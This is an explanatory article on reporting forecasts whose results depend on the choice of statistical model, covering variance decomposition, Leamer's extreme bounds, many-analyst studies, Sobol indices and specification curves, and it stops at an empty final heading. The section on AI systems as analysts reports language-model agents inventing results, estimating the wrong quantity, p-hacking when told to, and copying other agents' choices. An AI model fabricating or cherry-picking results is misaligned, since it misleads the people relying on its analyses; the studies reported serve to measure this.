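# Reporting forecasts and estimates that depend on the choice of model

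## What makes an estimate depend on its model?

Most published forecasts, and many published measurements, come from a statistical model, which is a set of assumptions about how the data arose. The model contains unknown numbers that the analyst estimates by fitting it to the data. Often the choice of model hardly matters. In other cases, two competent analysts can start with the same records, make different but reasonable assumptions, and get figures that differ greatly in size or even have opposite signs. Such a figure is a *model-dependent estimate*. It is hard to report because its margin of error normally assumes that the model is right, so readers cannot tell from it that another model would have given a different answer.

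The *estimand* is the quantity the analyst is trying to measure, and the estimate is the number the analyst gets. A *specification* is one complete set of the analytic choices used to produce the estimate: the data, the period, the definitions, the shape of the curve (its functional form) and the method of fitting it. There are more of these choices than a reader would guess from a finished paper. Young and Holsteen (2017), in *Model Uncertainty and Robustness*, proposed running an analysis under all combinations of them, including which other factors to hold constant, how to define the variables, how to calculate the error margin and even which estimation command to give the software.

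The *headline estimate* is the number or statement that goes into the title, abstract or summary and that other people repeat. It often appears without a margin of error. *In Praise of Confidence Intervals* (Romer, 2020) examined 105 empirical papers that three leading economics journals published in 2019. In 64% of them, the text (excluding tables and figures) mentioned none of the usual margins of error, and only about 24% gave one any prominence.

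### Counted quantities and modelled ones

Some estimands exist without a model, such as the number of burglaries that a town's police recorded last year. People may disagree about whether to include attempted break-ins, but once they agree on a definition, they can count the cases in the files.

A quality-adjusted price depends on how the analyst values changes in quality. Suppose that a laptop cost $1,000 last year and that this year's faster version also costs $1,000. Adjusted for quality, the price has fallen, but the size of the fall depends on what the extra speed is worth. An analyst who values the speed at $100 will report a fall of 10%, and one who values it at $250 will report 25%. No record exists that would show the right answer. Better data on what buyers pay for speed would narrow the range, but someone would still have to decide how to turn those payments into a value.

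Trends depend on a model more often than people notice. Finding the difference between last year's burglary count and this year's takes only subtraction. But a town council deciding whether to hire officers would want to know the underlying yearly change, and estimating that requires a judgement about how much of the difference is due to chance.

### Two models of a town's burglaries

That council can serve as a worked example, with invented numbers. The police supply yearly counts, and two analysts use different models to estimate the current underlying yearly change. Model A has one steady growth rate over the whole record, while model B allows the trend to bend partway through. Nobody can tell from the records, or from what is known about the town, which model is better, so both are defensible. Model A gives +4% a year and model B gives −3%.

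Each estimate has a standard error of 1 percentage point. A standard error is the typical size of the error that chance alone would produce. For example, the counts may change because a prolific burglar moves away or a cold winter keeps people at home, even if the underlying trend stays the same. The standard error measures *sampling uncertainty*, the error that remains if the model is right and only the data are limited. Researchers usually show this uncertainty with a 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the model is right, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way will contain the true value.

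For model A the interval runs from about 2% to 6%, and for model B from about −5% to −1%. Both exclude zero, so one analyst could report a statistically significant rise and the other a statistically significant fall. The intervals are 3 points apart at their closest. Chance is a poor explanation for this disagreement, because the estimates differ by 7 points and the standard error of that difference is at most 2 points, however their errors are correlated. The difference comes almost entirely from the analysts' choice of trend. Uncertainty about which specification is right is called *model uncertainty*, and neither interval includes it.

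The two analysts disagree, however, only if they were estimating the same quantity. If the first wanted the average change over the whole record and the second the change at its end, both could be right, since burglary may have risen by 4% a year on average and now be falling by 3%. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, required that the quantity of interest mean the same thing in every model being combined. He noted that predictions meet this condition automatically, because a future observation is common to all the models. The analysts can therefore check whether they disagree by comparing predictions. If the town now has 1,000 burglaries a year, model A predicts about 1,040 next year and model B about 970. These predictions can't both be close, and the council will learn from next year's count which is closer.

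### Splitting the variance

How much uncertainty do the two published intervals leave out? Statisticians add uncertainties as variances, a variance being the square of a standard error. Once each model has a weight, expressing how much credence it deserves, the total divides into two parts:

*total variance = average variance within the models + variance between the models' means*

V = Σ wᵢsᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − m̄)²

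Here wᵢ is the weight on model i (the weights add up to 1), mᵢ is its estimate, sᵢ is its standard error, and m̄ is the weighted mean of the estimates. In *Policy Evaluation in Uncertain Economic Environments*, Brock, Durlauf and West (2003) credit the formula to the economist Edward Leamer. They point out that even if every model has the same variance, the second part makes the overall variance larger than that value whenever the estimates differ.

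With equal weights on the two burglary models, m̄ is +0.5%, and each estimate lies 3.5 points away from it. (The formula needs this midpoint as a reference; whether it would make a sensible number to publish is another matter.) The sum is then:

V = (½ × 1² + ½ × 1²) + (½ × 3.5² + ½ × 3.5²) = 1 + 12.25 = 13.25

Each published interval reflects only the variance within a model, which is 1, and omits the variance between models, which is 12.25, or about 92% of the total. Including both raises the standard error from 1 point to 3.6.

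Weighting models equally is itself a choice. Slez (2019), in *The Difference Between Instability and Uncertainty*, found that equal weights and weights based on how well each model fits the data tend to give radically different results. In the burglary case, though, the between-model part remains most of the total variance even when the weights are far from equal. For two models, this part is w(1 − w) times the square of the gap between their estimates, where w is the weight on one model. With 90% of the weight on model A, it is 4.41, still about 82% of the total. Its share drops to roughly half only when model A has 98% of the weight. Publishing only model A's interval leaves this part out, because it implicitly gives model A 100% of the weight.

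A gap smaller than 7 points can also matter. With equal weights and equal standard errors, a gap of two standard errors between the estimates doubles the variance.

The same omission has been common in official practice. The National Academies' *Models, Uncertainty, and Confidence Intervals*, an appendix on the models that governments use to estimate the cost of policies, lists four sources of error: sampling variability, imprecise estimates of other inputs, faults in the data and misspecification (a wrong model). According to the appendix, the usual measures of error almost always leave out misspecification.

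### Where the concern came from

The best-known early complaint is Leamer's *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983). He wrote that econometricians fit many models, perhaps thousands, and report the one or few that please them, after which the textbook guarantees no longer apply. He distinguished sampling uncertainty, which shrinks as the sample grows, from "misspecification uncertainty", which does not. In his example, a roomful of volunteers measure a coin's width with rulers, and their average has a standard error of 0.013 millimetres. Three more rooms of volunteers would halve that error, but if the rulers are too crude, the true accuracy barely improves, and a micrometer is needed instead. In the burglary example, halving both standard errors cuts the within-model part of the variance from 1 to 0.25 but leaves the between-model part at 12.25, unless the new data also help to tell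 the two models apart. The share missing from each interval would therefore rise to 98%.

Leamer's main case was the death penalty. The estimand, murders deterred per execution, has to be modelled because nobody can count murders that did not happen. He regressed 1950 murder rates for 44 American states on about a dozen characteristics of the states, fitting an equation that gives each characteristic a separate effect. With all of them included, each extra execution was associated with 13 fewer murders, with a standard error of 7. He then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables must stay in the equation and which are doubtful, and calculated the lowest and highest effect each could obtain by manipulating the doubtful ones.

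| Researcher in Leamer's example | Variables that must stay in | Lowest estimate (murders per execution) | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.56 | −0.86 |
| Rational maximiser | Punishment and economic | −15.91 | −10.24 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Probability of execution | −28.66 | +1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic | −25.59 | +12.37 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social | −17.32 | +4.10 |

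Two of the five researchers would find deterrence whatever model they chose. The other three could find that executions increase murder. Leamer called an inference *fragile* if minor changes in the assumptions can reverse it, and he judged any conclusion about deterrence from these data too fragile to believe. The ordinary 95% interval just reached zero, so a careful reader already had reason for doubt. But the interval did not show that a researcher with respectable views might estimate 12 additional murders per execution.

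Leamer chose the essay's tone deliberately. He explained afterwards, in *Self-Interpretation*, that he had published the same ideas for years in a more formal style and that, as far as he could tell, they were widely ignored. His remedy, reporting the extreme estimates, was received less well than his diagnosis. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* proves that the extremes add nothing to a standard test for dropping variables, and argues that the method is as arbitrary as the selective reporting it was supposed to replace. Brock and colleagues think the most serious objection is that the method gives a badly fitting model as much weight as a good one. This seems right, because one absurd specification with the opposite sign should not be enough to discredit a finding. But they still agree with Leamer that an analyst has to account for fragility across specifications. According to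 The Incidental Economist's *Leamer’s EconTalk Interview*, the economists Angrist and Pischke similarly concluded that Leamer was right about the problem but not necessarily about the remedy.

Chatfield (1995), in *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference*, observed that standard methods assume a "true" model of known form, which many would regard as a fiction. He thought model uncertainty was likely to be more serious than other sources of error that statisticians had studied far more, and he listed overly narrow forecast intervals among its effects. In a later chapter, *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) explains why the usual correction, which allows for uncertainty about a model's parameter values, does not help much. The error from that uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate and is usually smaller than the error from using the wrong kind of model, though it can still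 matter with fewer than about 50 observations.

Draper's 1995 paper supplied the worked cases. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University assembled 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices, using ten leading models under each of twelve scenarios. The models' average price for 1986 was $39 a barrel in the median or "reference" scenario and $82 in one where OPEC's production capacity dropped. These figures do not conflict, because each assumes a different course of events. Differences among the ten models within a single scenario are disagreements. In the reference scenario, they implied a 90% range of about $27 to $51, but the actual price in 1986 was about $13.

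Draper later calculated what the forum's own material could have supported. He gave each scenario a probability, weighted the models equally, and added an allowance for ordinary forecasting error, which he chose himself because the forum had not estimated it. The total variance was 895, of which 354 came from differences between scenarios, 363 from differences between models and 178 from forecasting error. His 90% range ran from about $20 to $92. That range still misses $13, even though he knew the outcome, so the exercise was not much of a predictive success. But it did make a price of $13 unlikely rather than unthinkable. That matters because, by an estimate Draper cites, governments and companies had invested some $500 billion based on forecasts like the forum's.

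Draper's other case, the space shuttle *Challenger*, turned out differently. The shuttle exploded in January 1986 after a launch for which the forecast temperature was 31°F. No shuttle had flown below 53°F, so any estimate of the risk to the rubber seals in its booster rockets had to extend a curve well beyond the data. Draper fitted six models. The five that included a temperature effect were nearly indistinguishable over the temperatures already flown, but at 31°F their average probabilities of seal erosion at a given joint ranged from 0.54 to 0.97. Differences between models made up about 30% of the total variance, and the total was more than twice the variance given by the single model favoured in an earlier analysis. The earlier analysts had concluded that the danger of launching at 31°F was foreseeable and unacceptable. Including all six models strengthened the case for that conclusion.

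## How often does the choice of model change the answer?

One way to measure model dependence is to have several analysts separately answer the same question using the same data. Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, did this for a random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. Earlier projects of this kind had mostly used a single dataset, sometimes in a field known for its disagreements, so they may have shown the worst cases. From each study, Aczel and colleagues took one claim that an effect exists in a particular direction and gave it to at least five analysts with the original data. The 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses.

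To compare the results, the team converted as many as it could to Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, a teaching method that adds 2 points has a d of 0.2. The team treated two results as the same if they were within 0.05 of each other, or half a point on the exam. Only 34% of the reanalyses came that close to the original. This is a strict test, since the median original effect was 0.43. But even with a tolerance of 0.20, nearly half that median, only 57% were close enough.

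The conclusions changed less than the effect sizes. The analyst reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or an inconclusive one in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. The 2% probably understates how often the estimate changed sign, because an analyst who got a small estimate in the opposite direction with a wide margin of error would normally call it inconclusive.

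The share of claims that count as robust depends on how much agreement one requires. All the reanalysts supported the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies, and more than half did in 80.

Observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without intervening, held up less well than experiments:

| Measure in Aczel and colleagues | Experiments | Observational studies |
|---|---|---|
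| Reanalyses within 0.05 of the original effect | 44% | 28% |
| Reanalyses with the same conclusion | 82% | 69% |
| Studies in which every reanalyst reached that conclusion | 47% | 27% |

This is likely because an experimenter controls who receives the treatment, so the analyst has fewer other differences to adjust for. Larger samples did not help, which fits Leamer's point that taking more measurements with the same crude ruler doesn't remove its error. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert did not agree with the original more often either.

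The reanalysts also tended to find smaller effects, with a median of 0.35. Either the original authors leaned towards large effects or the reanalysts leaned towards small ones, and we can't tell which from the data. The reanalysts had seen the published study, which may have drawn them towards its methods, though some may have wanted to find something new. Each study had only about five analysts, so the full range of defensible answers could be wider than the range observed. But some of the disagreement may come from mistakes.

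### Red cards and vague questions

In the best-known project with a single dataset, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams, 61 analysts in all, whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and every referee those players had met in their careers. Two people who did not know the research question rated the players' skin tone from photographs, where available.

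The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference. The median was 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card are 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. The answers ranged from 0.89, or 11% lower odds, to 2.93, or nearly three times the odds. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect, nine found no significant effect, and none found a significant negative effect, so here too the disagreement was mainly about size and strength of evidence. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, the other factors that an analyst holds constant. Neither the teams' prior beliefs nor other analysts' ratings of their work explained much of the spread.

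The direction of a result is not always so stable. In 2022 a group led by Nate Breznau published the results of 73 teams that had tested one hypothesis about immigration and social policy on the same data. The teams disagreed about the sign of the effect, as Gao and Xiao (2026) point out in *When AI Analysts Disagree*. Gao and Xiao also describe a finance project in which 164 teams tested six hypotheses about a market, and the spread between teams was comparable to the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis. If the two are equal, the total variance is twice what one team would report.

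Two sociologists in Munich reanalysed the red-card data in 2021 and argued that much of the spread came from a vague question. The teams' reports showed that they had interpreted the question in at least four ways. Some teams compared the red-card rates of dark-skinned and light-skinned players without adjusting for anything. Most looked for discrimination, which means comparing players who are alike in other respects, such as position. Others looked for the combination of variables that best predicted red cards, and a few tried deliberately unorthodox methods to widen the pool of results.

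These readings call for different control variables, some of which would be errors in a study of discrimination. For example, a player who is sent off misses the rest of the match and at least the next one, so he has less time to score. Because the red card affects the number of goals, controlling for goals can distort the estimated effect of skin tone. When the sociologists limited the question to discrimination and ran hundreds of specifications, the results stayed within a narrow range.

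Their objection is a good one, because Draper's condition that the quantity of interest must mean the same thing in every model also applies to teams, and the red-card teams did not all meet it. At least part of the range from 0.89 to 2.93 therefore comes from teams answering different questions. But the sociologists also wrote the list of specifications they considered reasonable, and a stricter list will tend to give a narrower range. Their result shows that a precise question can remove much of the disagreement in one dataset. It doesn't show how much would remain if other people had drawn up the list.

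A separate mistake is to treat 29 teams as if they were 29 studies. In an ordinary meta-analysis, each study brings new data, so the error of the combined estimate shrinks as studies are added. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis for Many-Analysts and Multiverse Studies*, point out that an extra analyst brings no new data. Suppose that every team has the same standard error s, that the teams' underlying answers have a standard deviation of τ, and that there are K teams. The standard error of their average is then:

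*usual formula, for separate datasets: √((s² + τ²) / K)*

*formula for one shared dataset: √(s² + τ² / K)*

Bartoš and colleagues illustrate the problem with s = 0.15 and τ = 0.10. With 29 teams, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.033, while the correct one gives about 0.151, so the usual interval would be less than a quarter as wide as it should be. With enough teams, the usual formula would give a standard error near zero even if every team had run the same analysis. Both formulas apply only to the average across teams. The standard error for a single team's estimate also includes the full spread between teams, which makes it √(0.15² + 0.10²), or 0.18.

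### AI systems as analysts

Recruiting dozens of teams takes months or years, and the finance project took about 27 person-years. Researchers have therefore begun to use AI agents, language models that can write and run code and revise it based on the results. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) report in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that such agents capture much of the variation among human researchers while making each choice explicit.

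Agents can also be used to test how much disagreement remains when every analyst estimates the same quantity. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, specified that quantity in advance and then ran 4,946 analyses with four language models. They used three datasets: the red-card data; a randomised trial of whether AI assistance changes how long programmers take over a task; and American election surveys, used to estimate whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. A separate AI auditor read the record of every run and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity.

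Among the television-news runs that passed the audit, some estimates were positive and others negative. The agents differed in how many control variables they used, how they calculated standard errors and how they combined surveys from different years. Bertran and colleagues describe similar patterns in the other two datasets. So a vague question cannot fully explain why analysts disagree, although the auditor was a language model and may have passed some analyses that an expert would reject.

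They also varied the instructions. One group of agents received a neutral description of the hypothesis, a second read that it was plausible, and a third read that it was implausible. A fourth had to look for supporting results within conventional practice, and a fifth was explicitly encouraged to p-hack, which means trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the "implausible" and p-hacking instructions by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 points on the programming trial. Most of that gap reflects the deliberate search, since calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference.

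The auditor rejected 57% of the p-hacking runs and 23% of the neutral ones, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap was widest for the randomised trial, so being more robust does not seem to protect experiments from an analyst who wants a particular answer.

AI agents also agree for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. Before they examined any published papers, Gao and Xiao had 150 agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large American stock-market fund between 2015 and 2024. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found a typical rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be true because dollar volume also depends on the share price, so this is again a difference between estimands.

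Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five top-rated reports. Of the agents that had used dollars, 87% switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars, with no analytical reason for either move. On other hypotheses the agents converged on one measure, but largely by copying. Agreement between analysts who have read each other's work is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

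### Two checks of published papers

Gao and Xiao then examined ten papers from a leading management journal, first reproducing each paper's main result. One AI agent listed the analytic choices in each paper, another decided which alternatives were valid, and others ran and checked the resulting 1,755 specifications. Counting only the first result from any paper that had two, Gao and Xiao found that most specifications gave the published sign for nine of the ten papers. For only two papers did most specifications also give a statistically significant result.

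In one of the papers, 95% of the specifications had the published sign, but only 3% were statistically significant. The treatment applied to whole areas, but the authors calculated the margin of error at a finer level, which can overstate the amount of evidence. Calculating it at the area level left the estimate about as large as before, but the margin of error then included zero.

In five of the ten papers, an explicit assurance in the text failed when the agents tested it on the paper's own data. For instance, one paper stated that the results were similar without a certain group of treated units, but leaving that group out reduced the estimate to about zero. A statement that results are robust is therefore poor evidence that they are, unless the reader can see the alternative results.

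In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) got a much more reassuring result from 20 papers based on an American cancer registry. They tested 579 findings that an AI agent had fully reproduced, and their AI analysts flagged 55 (9.5%) as open to a major change under some alternative analysis. A co-author with medical expertise then examined ten of the flagged cases in depth. Nine did not show a consequential change under a defensible alternative, and the tenth needs further review.

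In one of the nine, an agent had changed the codes that define bone cancer, and the paper's result went from no significant improvement in survival to a significant one. But the new codes added 3,974 records and changed which patients the study covered, and the expert judged them less defensible than the original codes. The open case concerns a claim that head and neck melanoma is increasing mainly because of tumours in the nasal cavity. A direct comparison found no significant difference between the nasal trend and the others.

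The contrast between the two projects is smaller than it looks. Many of the cancer findings, such as the average age at diagnosis, are close to counts, so the choice of model affects them less, as with a town's recorded burglaries. The management papers instead estimate causal effects, mostly from observational data. Gao and Xiao also combined several changes and counted a loss of statistical significance as a failure, whereas the cancer analysts mostly changed one choice at a time and looked for major changes to a conclusion.

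The expert check also matters. No comparable specialist reviewed each alternative in the management papers. When Gao and Xiao repeated the exercise with another company's model, it reached the same overall verdict on only six of the ten papers. For one paper, the share of specifications that supported the published result was 0% with the significance test the first model used and 38% with the one the second used. The percentages in these audits therefore also depend on the choice of model. People may not do better with an AI system's help. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared the three kinds of team at assessing whether published research could be reproduced.

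Neither set of papers is a random sample. Gao and Xiao drew five of their ten at random and chose the others, while Liu and colleagues took ten of the most cited eligible papers and ten more recent ones. The expert reviewed only ten of the flagged cases and was a co-author of the study. I would rely more on Aczel and colleagues for the overall rate and use the two audits mainly as evidence about where to look.

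### From published findings to forecasts

None of these rates is the probability that a particular forecast would change under another model. In every project, the organisers gave all the analysts the same data, but forecasters choose their own. One person forecasting burglary might reasonably start from police records and another from a survey of victims. The 504 reanalyses could not show the disagreement that this choice adds.

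The 2% rate of opposite conclusions is an especially poor guide. Aczel and colleagues began with published claims that an effect exists, and a typical one was 0.43 standard deviations from zero, so only a large change could reverse it. A forecast growth rate is often close enough to zero that a small change can reverse it. For example, the town council's two models gave +4% and −3% a year.

The choice of model can also matter more when forecasts look further ahead. For next year, those two models differ by only about 70 burglaries, which the council might ignore. If each rate continued for ten years, today's 1,000 burglaries a year would become about 1,480 under model A and 740 under model B. Reanalysts of a finished study seldom have to extend a curve so far beyond the data, so their disagreements are weak evidence of how quickly long-range forecasts diverge.

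Nobody knows the true effect in most of the 100 studies, so the 74% measures how often analysts agreed with the original conclusions, which may have been wrong. With a forecast, the outcome eventually shows which model was closer. But readers of a forecast about 2040, or about an event that has never happened, must decide what to believe long before they can check it. They can compare the models in the meantime, but the models can all be wrong, as the ten oil-price models were in 1980.

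AI agents make that comparison affordable. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents cost $1,558 to run, including revisions. But all 150 fitted a trend by the same basic method, while 58% of the human teams in the finance project had used an approach that none of the agents tried. Gao and Xiao suspect that their instructions partly caused this. The shape of the trend can be the most important choice in a forecast, as it was for the burglaries. If all the agents had assumed steady growth, they would have given the council only model A's answer.

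## How can a forecaster find the assumptions that drive a number?

Forecasters usually find out which assumptions matter by changing each one in turn, rerunning the model and recording how far the result moves. They often draw the results as a tornado plot, a bar chart with one bar for each assumption. The method takes few runs. Ten assumptions, each with a low and a high alternative, need only 21, including the baseline. The results are also easy to interpret because each rerun changes only one assumption.

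It works well when each assumption adds its own amount to the result, whatever the others are. It can fail completely when assumptions multiply each other. Let

*Y = X₁ × X₂*

where each input is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and suppose that the forecaster's base case sets both to zero. Raising X₁ to 1 gives 1 × 0 = 0, and lowering it to −1 also gives 0. The same happens with X₂. No single change moves Y at all, so the forecaster would conclude that neither input matters, although Y can be anywhere from −1 to 1.

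Ordinary forecasts can have this form. For example, the number of burglaries that new police officers will prevent is the number of officers times the number each one prevents. If the base case is that the town hires nobody, changing the assumption about each officer's effect leaves the forecast at zero. A different base case only partly solves the problem. With both of Y's inputs at 0.5, moving either one across its full range takes Y from −0.5 to 0.5, which is half the true range.

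Changing one assumption at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of assumptions grows. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a cube whose three dimensions are three assumptions, with the base case at the centre. One-at-a-time changes reach the middle of each face but never a corner, where all three assumptions are extreme together. All the points they reach lie within a ball that just fits inside the cube and fills about half of it. With ten assumptions, the equivalent ball fills only 0.25% of the space, and the rest goes unexplored.

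That percentage does not measure the error in a forecast. If the effects of the ten assumptions simply add up, the forecaster can calculate the results at the corners from the single changes, without running the model there. But the forecaster has to know that the effects add up, and changing one assumption at a time can't show this.

Saltelli and colleagues also checked how often researchers use this method. They took the twenty most-cited papers on sensitivity analysis published between 2012 and 2017 in each of 19 fields, and kept 280 that contained a usable analysis. Researchers changed one input at a time in 34% of these papers and varied the inputs together in 41%. The rest were unclear or had no sensitivity analysis. In 57 papers, researchers changed one input at a time in a clearly nonlinear model, where equal changes in an input do not always have equal effects. For another 125, Saltelli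 and colleagues could not tell which method the researchers had used or whether the model was linear.

The overall failure rate depends on how one treats those 125. In the 2017 preprint of the same title, the team calculated a rate of 20% if all of them are sound, 65% if all are flawed and 37% if they are left out. The abstract of the published version gives 42%. The review's own headline figure is therefore a model-dependent estimate, though at least one paper in five fails under any of these assumptions.

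Habit and a lack of statistical training probably explain much of this, and models also tend to crash when several inputs change at once. Saltelli and colleagues, drawing on Leamer, also suggest a less innocent reason. A cost-benefit analysis that lets everything vary may show both large losses and large gains, a result the client may not want.

### Sobol's indices

A forecaster can instead draw values for all the assumptions at random, run the model thousands of times and look at the spread of the results. This measures the total uncertainty but does not explain where it comes from. The mathematician Ilya Sobol devised the standard way to divide it up. His *first-order index* is the share of the result's variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned the true value of one input:

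*Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)*

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result when input i stays at a given value and the others vary. The *total-effect index*, which Homma and Saltelli added in 1996, is the share that would remain, on average, if the forecaster learned every input except that one:

*Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)*

In the example, each input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/3, so Y has a variance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If the forecaster learns that X₁ is 0.8, Y becomes 0.8 × X₂, and its average is still 0. The average is also 0 for every other value of X₁, so S₁ = 0. If the forecaster learns X₂ instead, the remaining variance is X₂² × 1/3, which averages 1/9 over the possible values of X₂. That is the whole variance of Y, so T₁ = 1. The two inputs play the same role, so S₂ = 0 and T₂ = 1.

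The gap between an input's two indices measures its interactions, the effects that depend on the values of other inputs. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) explains that an input acts on its own if the indices are close, and that a large gap indicates strong interactions. In this example the gap is 1, the largest possible. The two total-effect indices add up to 2 because each includes the same interaction. *Towards Monte Carlo based Full Spectrum Modeling of Airborne Gamma-Ray Spectrometry Systems* (2024) also describes this double counting.

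The best input to research first is the one with the highest first-order index, because learning its value would narrow the forecast most. A forecaster can justify fixing an input at a convenient value only if its total-effect index is near zero. A low first-order index is not enough. OpenTURNS's *Estimate Sobol’ indices for the Ishigami function by a sampling method* uses a standard test function whose third input has a first-order index near zero but still affects the result, because it multiplies a term containing the first input. The first input has a first-order index of about 0.3 and a total-effect index of about 0.6.

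Both indices also depend on the ranges that the forecaster chooses. If X₁ lies between 0 and 2 instead of between −1 and 1, the same formula gives very different results:

| Index for Y = X₁ × X₂ | X₁ from −1 to 1 | X₁ from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order, X₁ | 0 | 0 |
| First-order, X₂ | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total-effect, X₁ | 1 | 0.25 |
| Total-effect, X₂ | 1 | 1 |

Someone who dislikes the answer can therefore change it by moving, narrowing or widening a range. Saltelli and colleagues recommend checking for this whenever a model's developers and users have unequal knowledge or power. They observe that regulated companies tend to inflate uncertainty to deter regulation, while regulators tend to do the opposite.

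### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Sobol's indices require a probability distribution for each input. That makes sense for a growth rate, but many analytic choices, such as whether to count attempted break-ins as burglaries, are not quantities. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026) points out that researchers often make such choices in ways that are defensible but have little basis in theory. A *multiverse analysis* runs every combination of the options on a stated list instead of picking one. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for decisions about preparing the data. Raw records can become many datasets, depending on what the researcher excludes or recodes, and each can give a different result.

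The town's burglary models show how it works. Suppose that the police have twenty years of counts and that every model is meant to estimate the same quantity, the underlying yearly change now. The analyst first lists the choices. The trend can be steady or can bend. The model can use all twenty years, the last ten or the last four. The counts can include attempted break-ins or leave them out. This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. Four yearly counts are too few to estimate a trend that bends, so the analyst drops the two combinations that would attempt it. The other ten give these invented results, in rising order:

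| Estimated yearly change | Trend | Years used | Attempted break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.4% | Can bend | 20 | Included |
| −3.0% (model B) | Can bend | 20 | Left out |
| −2.9% | Can bend | 10 | Included |
| −2.6% | Can bend | 10 | Left out |
| −2.5% | Steady | 4 | Included |
| −2.1% | Steady | 4 | Left out |
| +1.5% | Steady | 10 | Included |
| +1.8% | Steady | 10 | Left out |
| +3.6% | Steady | 20 | Included |
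| +4.0% (model A) | Steady | 20 | Left out |

A *specification curve* shows the same information in a graph. The analyst plots the estimates as dots from lowest to highest and puts a chart underneath with one row for each option. Marks below each dot show which options produced it, so a reader can see whether an option's estimates cluster at the low or high end.

All four models with a bending trend give a fall, and so do the two that fit a steady trend to the last four years. Whether the estimate is a rise or a fall therefore depends on whether the model allows a separate trend for recent years. The choice about attempted break-ins changes the estimate by at most 0.4 points and accounts for about 0.4% of the variance among the ten estimates. The council can stop arguing about that choice and look for evidence that the burglary trend really changed direction a few years ago.

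Once the analyst drops the two combinations, the four-year record occurs only with a steady trend, so the choices of trend and period are no longer independent. Sobol's indices become ambiguous as measures of importance when inputs depend on each other, according to *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024). The 0.4% is still meaningful because both ways of treating attempted break-ins occur with every remaining pair of trend and period. But the analyst can't divide the rest as clearly between trend and period.

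*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) applied the method to a disputed finding that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. The proposed explanation was that people find these storms less threatening and take fewer precautions. The paper identified five decisions in the analysis: which storms to exclude, how to measure femininity, what to control for, which type of regression to run and how femininity should enter the equation. Removing invalid and redundant combinations left 1,728 specifications.

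The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most of the estimates were positive, as in the original study, but only 37 were statistically significant. Twenty were negative, and these came from unusual combinations of choices, such as controlling for the logarithm of the damage in dollars but not for the year. Someone who wanted to claim that masculine names are deadlier could have published one of these twenty estimates, but the curve would have shown how unusual it was.

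The 1,728 estimates all come from the same storms, so they are not independent evidence. To test them together, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffle the names among the hurricanes, which removes any real link between names and deaths, and run every specification again. They repeat this many times to see what the curve looks like when names have no effect, then compare the real curve with those results. According to an account cited in FORRT's *Specification Curve Analysis*, this test and the style of graph are the main differences from a multiverse analysis. The published version, *Specification curve analysis* (2020), covers three findings from the hurricane paper and a study of job discrimination. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

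### Extreme bounds

Leamer's extreme bounds method, which he used on the death penalty, is the strictest form of this exercise because only the lowest and highest estimates count. For the ten burglary models, these are −3.4% and +4.0%. Their signs differ, so neither a rise nor a fall passes the test. The council learns less from these two numbers than from the full table because they do not show which choice is responsible for the difference. Leamer's method also varies only the control variables, as Simonsohn and colleagues point out, while a specification curve can include every analytic decision.

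The more specifications an analyst tries, the greater the risk that one absurd specification will make a sound result look fragile. Suppose that 999 models give growth in burglary of between 2% and 5%, and that the thousandth, which includes a year when the police lost half their files, gives −1%. Under Leamer's rule, the rise is fragile. Adding a specification can widen the bounds but never narrow them, so an analyst who tries 1,000 models will tend to look less reliable than one who tries ten.

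*Sensitivity Analyses of the Deterrence Hypothesis* tested extreme bounds analysis on well-known economic models of demand, production and investment in skills, and concluded that the method was flawed. Even if those models are fragile too, a test that rejects nearly everything can't help anyone choose between findings. Extreme bounds are more useful when they have the same sign, since then even the least favourable model on the list supports the conclusion. When the signs differ, the analyst should ask whether anyone would defend the model that produced the bound that contradicts the conclusion.

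### Break-even values

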